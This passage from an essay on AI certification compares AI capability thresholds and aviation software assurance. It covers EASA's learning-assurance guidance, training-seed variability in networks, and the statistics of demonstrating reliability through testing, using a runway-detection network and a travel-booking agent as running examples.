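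Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold.

The CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it covered models that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to cause far more damage than COVID-19 did. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold in version 3.3, which took effect in May. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the new test is whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. Anthropic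 calls the change a clarification, but replacing a world-leading specialist sounds harder than significantly helping a team.

A developer can set a threshold without listing everything the model might be used for. The argument for a model's safety can also be simple, as long as the model clearly lacks the capability. But a model could be below every threshold and still be useless as a travel agent, because a threshold leaves out most of what the bracket's page contains. It does not state what the agent should do when it books a trip or how often it may buy the wrong ticket.

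It may also be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.0 that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide this. Even its more exact-looking threshold for automating AI research, which refers to compressing two years of progress into one, needed clarifying. In April, after readers noted that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. Two months earlier, it had reported that ruling out that a model had crossed an older version of this threshold was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like.

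OpenAI's thresholds are also unsettled. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework that contains them. OpenAI has since proposed that AI companies agree on shared capability limits, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, objects that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. Even a better measure would show only how capable a model is.

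Once a model crosses a threshold, somebody has to decide how often the safeguards may fail. For CB-1, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it does not define "significantly" with a number. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also states its main claims in words rather than numbers. For example, it calls a certain kind of hidden misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, "very unlikely". Bloomfield and Rushby complain that people speak of existential risk, which should require more rigor than aircraft software does, but rely on weak methods such as ordinary testing and staged attacks.

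### Certifying one use at a time

Regulators may not need to certify a general model on its own. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers, and assesses software as part of a specific function in a specific airplane. A regulator could likewise approve a travel-booking assistant for one company's staff without approving the language model inside it for anything else.

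The requirements for such an assistant might fit on a page. It must book the right dates for the right traveler, stay under a price limit and ask before buying a non-refundable ticket. Testers could count violations, and one failure in a thousand bookings might be tolerable because a wrong ticket costs money but doesn't endanger lives. Bloomfield and Rushby think properly randomized tests could give adequate confidence for some such uses, if the statistical assumptions hold. They don't think typical AI benchmarks qualify. Narrowing the use can also remove hazards. A system that gives medical advice never needs instructions for making chemical weapons, so its developers can prevent it from requesting them from the language model.

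This is the most promising way to get a usable requirement for an agent, but it takes a lot of work. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the application's developers, who may know little about how the model was trained, would have to describe the environment, analyze the hazards and write the requirements. They would have to repeat this work for each new use, which removes much of the appeal of a general-purpose agent. The approval also depends on keeping the agent within the approved use. Shaw warns that successful products tend to take on new responsibilities, and that people should demand more confidence in them as this happens. A company that likes its booking assistant may soon want it to approve expenses and write to customers, which a page of requirements about tickets would not cover.

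## Controlling the process that produces the system

Some of the evidence that a product meets a requirement can come from how it was made. Engineers call this process assurance. It can show that the five-hundredth unit is the same as the one that passed the tests, and it can give reason to think the design was sound. NASA freezes the printing process for a metal bracket mainly to keep the units the same. Neural networks are easy to copy exactly, and for them regulators hope that process control will provide evidence that the design is sound.

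### Keeping every unit the same

A 3D printer forms the metal as it builds each part, so a worn printer component or a bad lot of powder can weaken one bracket in a series. Manufacturers guard against this by freezing the printer's settings and testing witness specimens printed alongside the brackets. These controls can't correct a bad design, so engineers rely on stress analysis and load tests to rule one out.

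A trained network is a file, so anyone can compare cryptographic hashes to confirm that the copy in the five-hundredth airplane matches the tested one bit for bit. Testing also doesn't harm the network, so it doesn't need a witness specimen to be tested in its place, as a bracket does. Testers can run a million images through the same network that will fly.

The equipment around the network still varies. The camera on one airplane may be slightly out of focus, so the network receives images unlike those in the tests. The slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), which describe a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, treat sensors, graphics processors and memory as ordinary hardware that fails at random. Manufacturers would control and inspect these items much as they do now.

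Identical copies also share every fault. A hidden void weakens only one bracket, but if the network misclassifies a wet taxiway as a runway, the same error will occur on every airplane that carries it in the same conditions. A second copy on board doesn't protect against this, because it produces the same output from the same image. The agent has this problem on a larger scale. If a travel website changes its layout in a way that leads one copy to buy the wrong ticket, thousands of users may get wrong tickets on the same day.

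### How conventional software earns trust from its process

Conventional software also consists of perfect copies with shared faults. It doesn't corrode or wear out, so it fails because of mistakes in its specification or design. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) explains why aviation regulators don't rely on testing alone to find these mistakes. Statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate a rate of one failure per 1,000 to 10,000 hours, which is far from one per billion. Regulators therefore look at how carefully the developers worked.

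DO-178C, the current edition of the aviation software standard, assigns software to one of five levels according to the consequences of its failure, from level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. The standard sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. Developers refine the requirements into more detailed ones, write code to meet them and test the code against them. At each step, they check the result against that of the previous step. At the higher levels, somebody other than the author must do many of these checks.

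Suppose the system is required to sound a warning if the airplane is low and its landing gear is still up. A reviewer can find the few lines of code that do this, read them and see which tests exercise them. If the reviewer finds a line that no requirement calls for, they can ask why it is there. The process therefore repeatedly puts a small piece of the design in front of a person who can understand it.

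Even so, it is hard to infer a low failure rate from a careful process. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter on software safety standards, states that nobody has reliably shown a causal link between process methods and product quality. Quality also depends on how well people apply the methods. For example, a company might have a summer intern use a mathematical proof tool to check its design against the requirements. The company could then claim to have used the recommended method, even if the intern had misread the requirements or misused the tool.

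Habli and colleagues quote the safety researcher John McDermid, who found that the evidence did not support the assumption that more demanding processes produce software with lower failure rates. He acknowledged that his assessment was not conclusive. DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, also stated that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate for it.

Aviation's safety record is the best reply. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure to check a system properly against its safety requirements, so something in the practice evidently works. But companies that follow the standard also employ experienced engineers and build in backup systems, and their airplanes have pilots who can step in, so we can't tell from the record how much the process contributes.

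Habli and colleagues would keep the process but give it a smaller role. In their view, a rigorous process makes its outputs, such as test results, more trustworthy. Developers then need a separate argument that those outputs show the product performing each safety function. For example, the records can establish that a test log describes the software installed in the airplane, but someone still has to argue that the tests were the right ones. This smaller role also works well for neural networks. If the runway network's developers can prove that the test images stayed out of training, we have much better reason to believe the test score.

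### Learning assurance, step by step

Reviewers cannot read the design of these AI systems piece by piece. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards, identify this as a gap in the existing standards, which are based on the assumption that people designed the software for other people to understand.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes learning assurance, a form of process assurance for machine learning that requires documented control of requirements, data, training and verification. Aviation Today (2021) quotes EASA's early reasoning that assurance should shift to the data, the learning and its verification. EASA also spoke of opening the black box "as much as practicable", so it did not mean to give up on explanation altogether.

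Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements leading down one side to the code and checks leading up the other. EASA adds a second V for learning, making a W. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest guidance, explains that the added V covers the data that shape the model, while the original V covers the model's implementation on the aircraft. The runway network would go through the W roughly as follows.

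**Requirements.** The developers state what the network must do and list its operating conditions, which EASA calls the operational design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats such definitions as central to learning assurance. According to the blog post, EASA uses the domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Nobody can point to the requirement behind a particular weight, but developers can show that an image falls inside the conditions they prepared the network for. This is much weaker than tracing a line of code to a requirement, which shows what the line is for, because it establishes only that the network ought to get the image right.

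**Data.** The developers then collect and label images and check that the set is complete (it covers all the relevant conditions) and representative (it contains them in about the proportions that occur in service). These aims can conflict. If one approach in a thousand involves snow, a representative set of 10,000 images contains about ten with snow, which may be too few for training or testing.

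Completeness is also hard to check. Ten airports, five kinds of weather, four times of day and five distances make 1,000 combinations, and the list would still omit patchy snow if nobody had thought of it. NASA's engineers know from metallurgy which printer settings to freeze, but the network's developers have no comparable theory of which image properties will matter. EASA supported a research project called MLEAP to develop practical methods for judging whether data are complete and representative. EASA notes in a report that researchers still have to find efficient and practicable ways to comply with its guidance in several areas.

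Labels need checking as well, particularly if another AI system produced them. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sensibly proposes that an AI tool of any kind may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but does need it if they rely on that output in safety-related work without verifying it. By this rule, a company that let an AI system mark the runway corners in a million images and checked only a few would have to qualify that system too.

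**Training.** The developers choose a type of network and a training procedure, and record both. EASA's *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) lists the trade-off between bias and variance among the challenges at this stage. A network with high bias is too simple to capture the pattern in the data, while one with high variance follows its training images so closely that a different sample would have produced a noticeably different network. Developers usually compare several versions on a separate set of validation images and keep the best.

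**Verification of the trained model.** The developers measure the chosen network's performance on images they did not use to train or select it. They also test its robustness, for example by adding glare or blur. In 2021, EASA said the main challenge was to guarantee that a network trained on a sample of data will perform adequately on data it has not seen. A well-run process ensures that the sample was drawn fairly, but the guarantee also depends on what the tests can show.

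**Implementation.** Developers typically train a network on large computers in a data center and then convert it to run on a small one in the airplane. The conversion may round the weights to fewer digits, which changes some of the answers slightly. Developers therefore have to verify the converted network again, on the actual hardware and together with the conventional software around it. Existing aviation standards apply almost unchanged to this step, because engineers know that the converted program should give the same answers as the original, within a stated tolerance.

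Most of these steps have a counterpart in NASA's procedure for printed parts. The dataset corresponds to the powder, the training settings to the laser settings, and the file hashes to the serial numbers. Learning assurance has nothing like the stress analysis that shows a bracket made from good metal will bear its loads.

### What the rules cover so far

None of this is binding yet. Under its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA plans to set up a general framework, add guidance on how to comply, and then adapt the rules for particular fields such as airworthiness and air traffic control.

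EASA proposed the general framework, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications in response to the European Union's AI Act. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, by September 2026 EASA had not yet answered the comments on the first proposal or published the second, which is to apply the framework to individual fields of aviation.

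The technical guidance is moving ahead of the rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for comment until August 12. It adds guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and on advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, it also covers large language models, but only in systems built for specific jobs. It places artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could do any task, outside what anyone can currently certify. A company could perhaps use this guidance for a language model that summarizes maintenance reports, but it would be little help with an agent that takes on whatever a user asks.

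SAE International and EUROCAE are working on the standard that developers would follow (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE). In August 2025, they were dealing with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026.

The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before deployment. Developers will not be able to use it for systems that a hazard assessment puts above level C, the level for failures that are serious but neither hazardous nor catastrophic. The committees say this limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. A runway network that pilots use as a cross-check in clear weather might qualify, but one that guided an airplane through fog with no backup would not.

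I think the limit fairly reflects how much confidence the process can currently provide. If a documented process were enough to justify confidence in a design, a more demanding version could support level A, as DO-178C does for conventional software.

### The same process can produce different networks

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) presents direct evidence that a controlled training process determines less about the resulting network than it appears to. In the paper, a training process is underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. Those networks may have learned different things, and the score is no basis for preferring one over another.

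The team trained 50 networks to classify photographs, using the same structure, training images and settings but different random seeds. A seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. On ordinary held-out photographs, the networks got about 76% right, with a standard deviation of roughly a tenth of a percentage point, so by that measure they were interchangeable. On photographs the team had made coarse and blocky, average accuracy fell to about 20%, and the standard deviation was more than ten times as large.

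A sensible approval would exclude the blocky photographs, since all 50 networks did badly on them, but the team found a similar pattern in a more realistic case. Networks trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina varied more on pictures from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. A clinic or an airline might well buy a new type of camera after its system is approved.

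McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) found an even wider spread in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained the language model BERT 100 times to determine whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of one small added component. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested the models on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, where the first does not imply the second, such as "the judge thanked the witness" and "the witness thanked the judge". On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

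These sentences are short, ordinary English, so nobody could dismiss them as damaged input. A certifier who had audited all 100 runs would have found identical data, code and settings, and nearly identical test scores. The certifier could not have used those records to tell the model that always failed on these sentences from the one that was right two-thirds of the time.

More recent work suggests that such variation isn't inevitable. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues studied 50 training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes. Training generally followed a very consistent course across seeds, although a few runs were clear outliers. This is encouraging for treating training as a repeatable process, but it doesn't contradict the earlier results, because models can look alike on common measures and still differ on a case nobody has measured. The largest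 of these models also had only 410 million weights, far fewer than the models behind today's agents.

Process control is still useful because it rules out varying data and settings as causes of the differences. But whereas a tightly controlled printer produces metal with a narrow, known range of strengths, tightly controlled training can produce models that score similarly on tests and vary widely in their behavior elsewhere.

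### What a witness specimen for a training run would be

If the process leaves part of the outcome to chance, developers could measure how much. They could train several extra networks with the same data and settings as the one that will fly but different random seeds, and put them all through the same difficult tests. These networks would be the closest equivalent to the test bars that a producer prints alongside a bracket.

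Sibling networks would serve a different purpose, though, because developers don't need a stand-in for the flying network. Siblings can show whether the flying network is good because the process reliably makes good networks or because this run happened to turn out well. If ten siblings behave very differently in patchy snow, the training data evidently don't determine what a network should do there. Developers then know to collect more images of snow or to exclude it from the approved conditions.

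Developers could also copy NASA's practice of printing some specimens at the extremes of the permitted settings. They might train one sibling network without the images from a certain airport and another with 1% of the labels deliberately wrong. If small changes like these make a large difference, the process is fragile even though the final network passed its tests.

Agreement among sibling networks is weaker evidence than disagreement. If a process produces a bad network one time in four, ten runs will still all produce good ones about 6% of the time (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056). The siblings can also agree because they share a fault. If every training image of a certain airport shows the same truck parked beside the runway, all ten may learn to rely on the truck.

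A more fundamental difference from metal is that no theory lets anyone calculate one sibling's behavior from another's, whereas mechanics relates the strength of a test bar to the strength of the bracket. Testing siblings therefore gives evidence about the process but little about any one network it produces.

For the runway network, training ten siblings is affordable because each can start from a network that others have already trained. For the agent, training ten language models from scratch would cost about ten times as much as training one. Its developer could train much smaller siblings on the same data, but a small model lacks many of the abilities that make the large one worrying. The developer could also repeat only the last and cheapest stage of training. The BERT results show that this can reveal a lot, because all the variation there came from the final stage. But every sibling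 would inherit any flaws in the model they started from.

Often the company applying for approval will not have trained the model. A firm that builds a travel-booking assistant on another company's language model may never see the training data or the records of the training run. EASA suggests that authorities ask early what documentation and audit access they need, and which evidence requires independent assessment. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's latest guidance would allow off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on how critical their function may be and a careful evaluation of their performance. An applicant using such a model can offer little evidence about how it was trained and must rely almost entirely on tests.

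## What a sample of tests can prove

If the runway-finding network failed on one image in a thousand, it would still get all of 300 test images right about three times in four. A test with no failures can therefore only put an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends on the number of cases tested.

### The limit a clean record sets

Let p be the probability that a system fails on a case drawn at random from its expected use. If the cases are independent, the system passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Evaluators commonly ask for 95% confidence, which means that they rule out every failure rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

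(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 300 clean images limit the network's failure rate to about 1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give tables of both figures for safety engineers. A single failure among the n cases raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n, so testers who see one need over half as many cases again to support the same claim.

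The 95% means that a system worse than the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular system is better than the limit, which also depends on how plausible that was before the test.

Materials engineers use the same arithmetic for metal. They have two standard strength values, A-basis and B-basis. They can say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of the metal is stronger than the A-basis value, and that at least 90% is stronger than the B-basis value. The simplest way to find such a value is to break many specimens and take the weakest result. Suppose that exactly 99% of the metal is stronger than some strength s. The chance that all of 299 specimens are stronger than s is 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. The other 95% of the time, the weakest specimen is no stronger than s, so its strength is a safe A-basis value. A B-basis value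 takes only 29 specimens, because 0.9²⁹ is also just under 5%. Engineers who can justify an assumption about how the strengths are distributed need fewer specimens.

Engineers can accept that 1% of the metal may be weaker than the figure they use, because they also use mechanics to keep the loads well below it. For a network, the tests have to establish the failure rate directly. Pai required the network that looks for No Entry signs to miss a sign in at most one image in ten. Testers could confirm this with 29 independent images, the same number as for a B-basis value, if the network missed no signs. But the whole system is allowed to miss a sign in only 2 of 10,000 taxi operations, and confirming that takes 15,000 operations without a miss, which an airline could manage in a trial.

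### Why a billion hours is out of reach

To show that catastrophic failures occur at most once in a billion hours, testers would need three billion hours without one. That would take one copy of the system about 340,000 years, or a thousand copies 340 years. Suppose an airline used the runway network once on every 90-minute flight and a wrong answer would be catastrophic. Testers would then need two billion landings without a wrong answer, but all the airplanes of a modern type together make at most about a billion flights.

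Two papers published in 1993 concluded that cleverer statistics could not avoid this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

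Butler and Finelli also considered reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that developers find and fix. In an earlier experiment, removing six bugs had cut one program's probability of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. Butler and Finelli assumed that the improvement would continue at the same pace and that the program would process ten inputs a second. Developers would then have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Each fix makes a program more reliable, but the remaining bugs take longer to find because they rarely cause failures.

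They found an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, a system that fails at the target rate could be expected to show a failure in about 16 months of testing. Flight control software receives at least ten inputs a second, so testing at that speed would be no faster than using it. The developers of the runway network can process stored images much faster than an airplane collects them, but they would still need images from billions of different landings. Simulated images are useful only if the simulator reproduces whatever makes real ones difficult.

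The other paper was by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. In a 2011 article looking back on it, they recall that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours prompted the work. Their best-known result is that if a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about even. One way to derive this is to treat every failure rate as equally likely beforehand. The chance of m more clean hours is then

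n / (n + m),

which is one half when m equals n. To be 95% sure of the next thousand hours, testers would need 19,000 clean ones. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that developers who did reach an extreme target would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time, and that better mathematics was unlikely to change this.

### How prior confidence stretches the evidence

The even-odds rule applies when testers know nothing else about the system. Engineers usually know a lot about conventional aviation software because they have read the design and checked each step. Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge. They start with a prior, a probability distribution that represents how likely each failure rate seems before testing, and update it with the test results.

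A full prior is hard to justify. An assessor might have grounds to be 80% confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses, because similar systems did, but no grounds for choosing how to spread the probability within that range. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the arbitrary part of such a prior can determine the answer when tests produce few or no failures. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, then reports the least favorable conclusion from all the priors that fit that statement.

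Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which engineers are 95% confident that a system contains no faults. After n hours without a failure, they can expect another 10n failure-free hours. Under the even-odds formula, the chance of lasting that long would be only 1 in 11.

The calculation behind such a claim is short. Let θ be the prior confidence that the system has no faults, and suppose that otherwise it fails at some rate λ. The chance of m more clean hours after n clean hours is

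P = (θ + (1 − θ)·e^(−λ(n+m))) / (θ + (1 − θ)·e^(−λn)).

The cautious assessor uses whichever failure rate λ makes P smallest. A very high rate would already have caused a failure during the test, and a very low one would be unlikely to cause a failure later, so the worst case lies in between. If θ = 0.95 and m = 10n, P is at least 96%.

Most of that comes from the prior. Someone who is 95% sure that the system has no faults must already be at least 95% sure that it will never fail. The testing raises the probability of no failure to 96% over the next 10n hours and to almost 99% over the next n hours, so it helps most over periods not much longer than the test.

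Engineers can use this to extend an approval in steps, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. An airplane system needs to be safe for about a billion hours over the fleet's life, but only a few airplanes will carry it in the first year. Confidence for 100,000 hours may be enough for that year, and the tenfold gain reduces the testing needed to 10,000 hours. If the first year passes without a failure, its flying hours support a claim about the second year, when more airplanes carry the system, and so on.

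The safety researcher Philip Koopman has criticized this approach when it relies only on tests and accumulating experience, but Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts it if there are good grounds for the prior confidence. He also points out that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but think this is ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the first day. Each step relies on the future resembling the past, so developers have to account for any change in the software or its surroundings.

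Such a prior is hard to justify for the runway network. Bloomfield and Rushby's engineers get their confidence from understanding the design, and nobody understands the network's design well enough for that. The network is also almost certainly not fault-free, since Valentin and colleagues' network missed the corners by several pixels on average in images it had not seen. An assessor could at most hope to defend a prior that its failure rate is low, and the evidence for that would come mainly from other tests.

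Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest taking the prior from simpler equipment around the network. A self-driving car may have a conventional subsystem that only stops it safely, which engineers can verify with conventional methods. They could then ask how many similar subsystems that passed the same checks later turned out to be free of faults. An airplane could have conventional software that rejects the network's position estimate if it doesn't match the other instruments. This approach would support confidence in the combined system, but very little in the network itself. For the agent, a conventional program could enforce a price limit, but no simple program can check whether the agent interpreted the request as the user intended.

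### How many miles a driverless car has to drive

Driverless cars show how much the prior matters. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) starts from the death rate for human drivers in the United States in 2013, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver.

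They then suppose that the developers aimed for a car a hundred times safer than a human driver, and that an assessor has some confidence θ, before any road testing, that they succeeded. In the worst case, the car is either exactly as good as the developers' target, ε, or only just worse than the human rate, p. The number of clean miles needed for 95% confidence is then

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

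Zhao and colleagues give the results for prior confidence of 10% and 90%. The same formula gives the other two rows.

| Confidence before road testing that the car is 100 times safer | Miles without a death needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts at 50% needs almost as many miles as the simple rule requires. One who starts at 95% needs none, which follows from the mathematics but should worry anyone who reads the certificate. Under this method, no number of clean miles can support a claim that the car is safer than the developers' target, because the assessor began with no opinion about how likely it was to beat that target.

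Waymo's published safety data cover 127 million miles driven by its robotaxis without a human driver through September 2025. Even if nobody had died in a crash during those miles, the 3/n rule would only put the upper bound on the death rate at about 2.4 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human figure. The assessor who started at 90% would have been satisfied long before 127 million miles, while the one who started at 10% would want another 350 million.

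Less severe crashes are more common, so the same mileage provides more evidence about them. Waymo reports about 91% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. This is the company's own comparison, but it is based on enough crashes to be informative. Deaths are harder to compare, in part because the figure of 1.09 covers every kind of American road, while the robotaxis drove mostly on city streets. Waymo has also changed its software over those miles, so they were not all driven by the same system.

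### Drawing the cases from real use

All these calculations assume that testers draw their cases at random from the operational profile, the probability distribution of situations the system will meet in use. To do this, testers have to know the profile, sample from it correctly and reproduce the real surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that using a system "randomly" is not enough.

Small departures from past operating conditions can matter a lot. Ladkin and Littlewood describe critical software with a hidden maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. If that combination never occurred in the past but comes up now and then in a new installation, a long clean record elsewhere is no evidence that the software will work there. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS.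 The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Years of clean operation would not have revealed this dependence if GPS had always been available.

For the runway network, developers can estimate the profile fairly well from airline schedules and weather records. They could draw flights at random from a year of operations and collect the camera images from each. But the resulting failure rate applies only to that mix of flights. Suppose the network always fails in patchy snow, which occurs on one approach in 2,000. Its overall failure rate may be as low as 0.05%, and it would then pass a test of 1,000 random approaches about 60% of the time. An airline in northern Norway that meets such snow on one approach in 20 would see the network fail 5% of the time.

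The agent's developer may have records of what people asked earlier versions to do, and a random sample of those requests would be much better evidence than a list of tasks that testers made up. But people find new uses for a more capable agent, and websites change. Some users will also search for requests that make the agent misbehave. An attacker who tries thousands of variations and keeps the one that works is not choosing requests at random, so a low average failure rate is weak evidence that the agent will resist such attacks.

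Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, considers a similar difficulty with operating systems. How an operating system behaves can depend on everything that has happened since it started, so the whole sequence of inputs from start-up to shutdown counts as one test case. No two sequences are alike, and the recorded ones are a tiny fraction of those possible. Ladkin concludes that establishing an operating system's reliability from such a record is close to infeasible, because the same sequences would have to occur again in future use.

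That is stricter than the mathematics requires. A pollster can estimate how a country will vote from a random sample, even if the people sampled are not the same ones who later vote. Likewise, past and future sessions can all be different if they come from the same distribution. But Ladkin is right that somebody has to show that they do. It is hard to see how anyone could show this for the agent, whose sessions also run from a first instruction through hundreds of dependent steps.

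### When failures come in clusters

The second assumption is that the cases are independent. Like Pai's images of a single sign, images from one approach tend to fail together. Suppose a system is correct on all 10,000 test images from 20 approaches. The 95% limit on its failure rate is 0.03% if testers count images, but about 14% if they count approaches, which is the right unit for a claim about landings.

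Software can also create dependence through its memory, because one failure may corrupt stored data and make the next more likely. Ladkin notes that some protection systems in nuclear power plants avoid this by returning to the same initial state after each use. The runway network also avoids it, because its weights are frozen and it treats each image without reference to the last. Only the similarity of the images connects its errors, and testers can largely deal with that by counting whole approaches from different days and airports. An agent remembers what it has done during a session, so an early misunderstanding can affect everything it does afterwards. Separate sessions are not independent either when one website change affects thousands of copies of the agent.

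Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to cases where assessors are not sure that their tests are independent. They found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless and sometimes too optimistic. They also found that a record with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with a few. If an assessor starts with too little confidence, continued success may eventually lower it.

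The reason is that a system with a long clean run may be reliable, or it may fail in clusters and have been tested between them. A driverless car that cannot cope with heavy rain will have a perfect record during a dry summer. A few scattered failures would be evidence against clustering, but a perfect record leaves the possibility open. This is a worst-case result that depends on beliefs most assessors would not hold. In practice, it means testers should deliberately vary the conditions instead of only adding more hours of the same kind.

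### Knowing a failure when it happens

Testers must also be able to tell whether the system passed. Ladkin lists perfect failure detection among the conditions for using these statistics, which means detecting even failures hidden by other failures.

For the runway network, testers can use the runway's surveyed position and an accurate record of the airplane's position to calculate where the corners should appear. The calculation has its own errors, so testers cannot confirm a failure rate of one in 10,000 with reference positions that are wrong once in 1,000. For the agent, a person or another language model has to judge whether it did what the user wanted. If the judge overlooks one failure in ten at random, the limit rises only from 3/n to about 3.3/n. If the judge never recognizes a certain kind of failure, such as a polite email that discloses something confidential, no number of tests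 will reveal it.

The amount of detail testers record can also matter. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026), Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor in a driverless car that decides whether to allow a planned maneuver or intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Salako and Muhammad asked whether an assessor who knows that it failed, but not in which way, can still reach a cautious conclusion.

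The missing detail makes no difference when there are no failures, but it can make an enormous difference after a single failure. In one of their examples, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough to satisfy the assessor, and then fails once. An assessor who ignores the types of failure needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. One who takes the types into account needs about 10 trillion, if there is evidence that neither type can be rarer than some minimum. Without such evidence, confidence falls to zero and no further testing can restore it.

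This happens because the cautious assessor has to consider every possibility the evidence allows. One is that a good monitor's only failures would be false alarms. If the monitor then misses a danger, it cannot be a good one of that kind. An assessor who only counts failures never considers this possibility, so a method designed to be cautious gives an optimistic answer. Salako and Muhammad chose the numbers for illustration, and they assume that the record of what counts as a failure is correct.

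The runway network can also fail in at least two ways, by giving wrong corners or by giving none, so its developers should record which occurred. An agent may buy the wrong ticket, disclose a secret, delete a file or do something nobody has thought of. Its developers cannot list every type of failure, so they could hardly show that each type has some minimum rate.

The last assumption is that the tested system is the one people will use. The runway network can meet this assumption because its developers freeze the weights, although a new camera would violate it. An agent's developer may update the model every few months, and after each update it is unclear how much of the old evidence still applies.

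### Whether software has a failure rate at all

Some engineers think these statistics should not be applied to software at all. The standards also differ from one another on this. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing and includes a table of the hours needed, which reach three billion for its highest level at 95% confidence. The aviation standard DO-178C gives no guidance on methods for predicting software reliability from development data, on the grounds that none gave results that deserved confidence.

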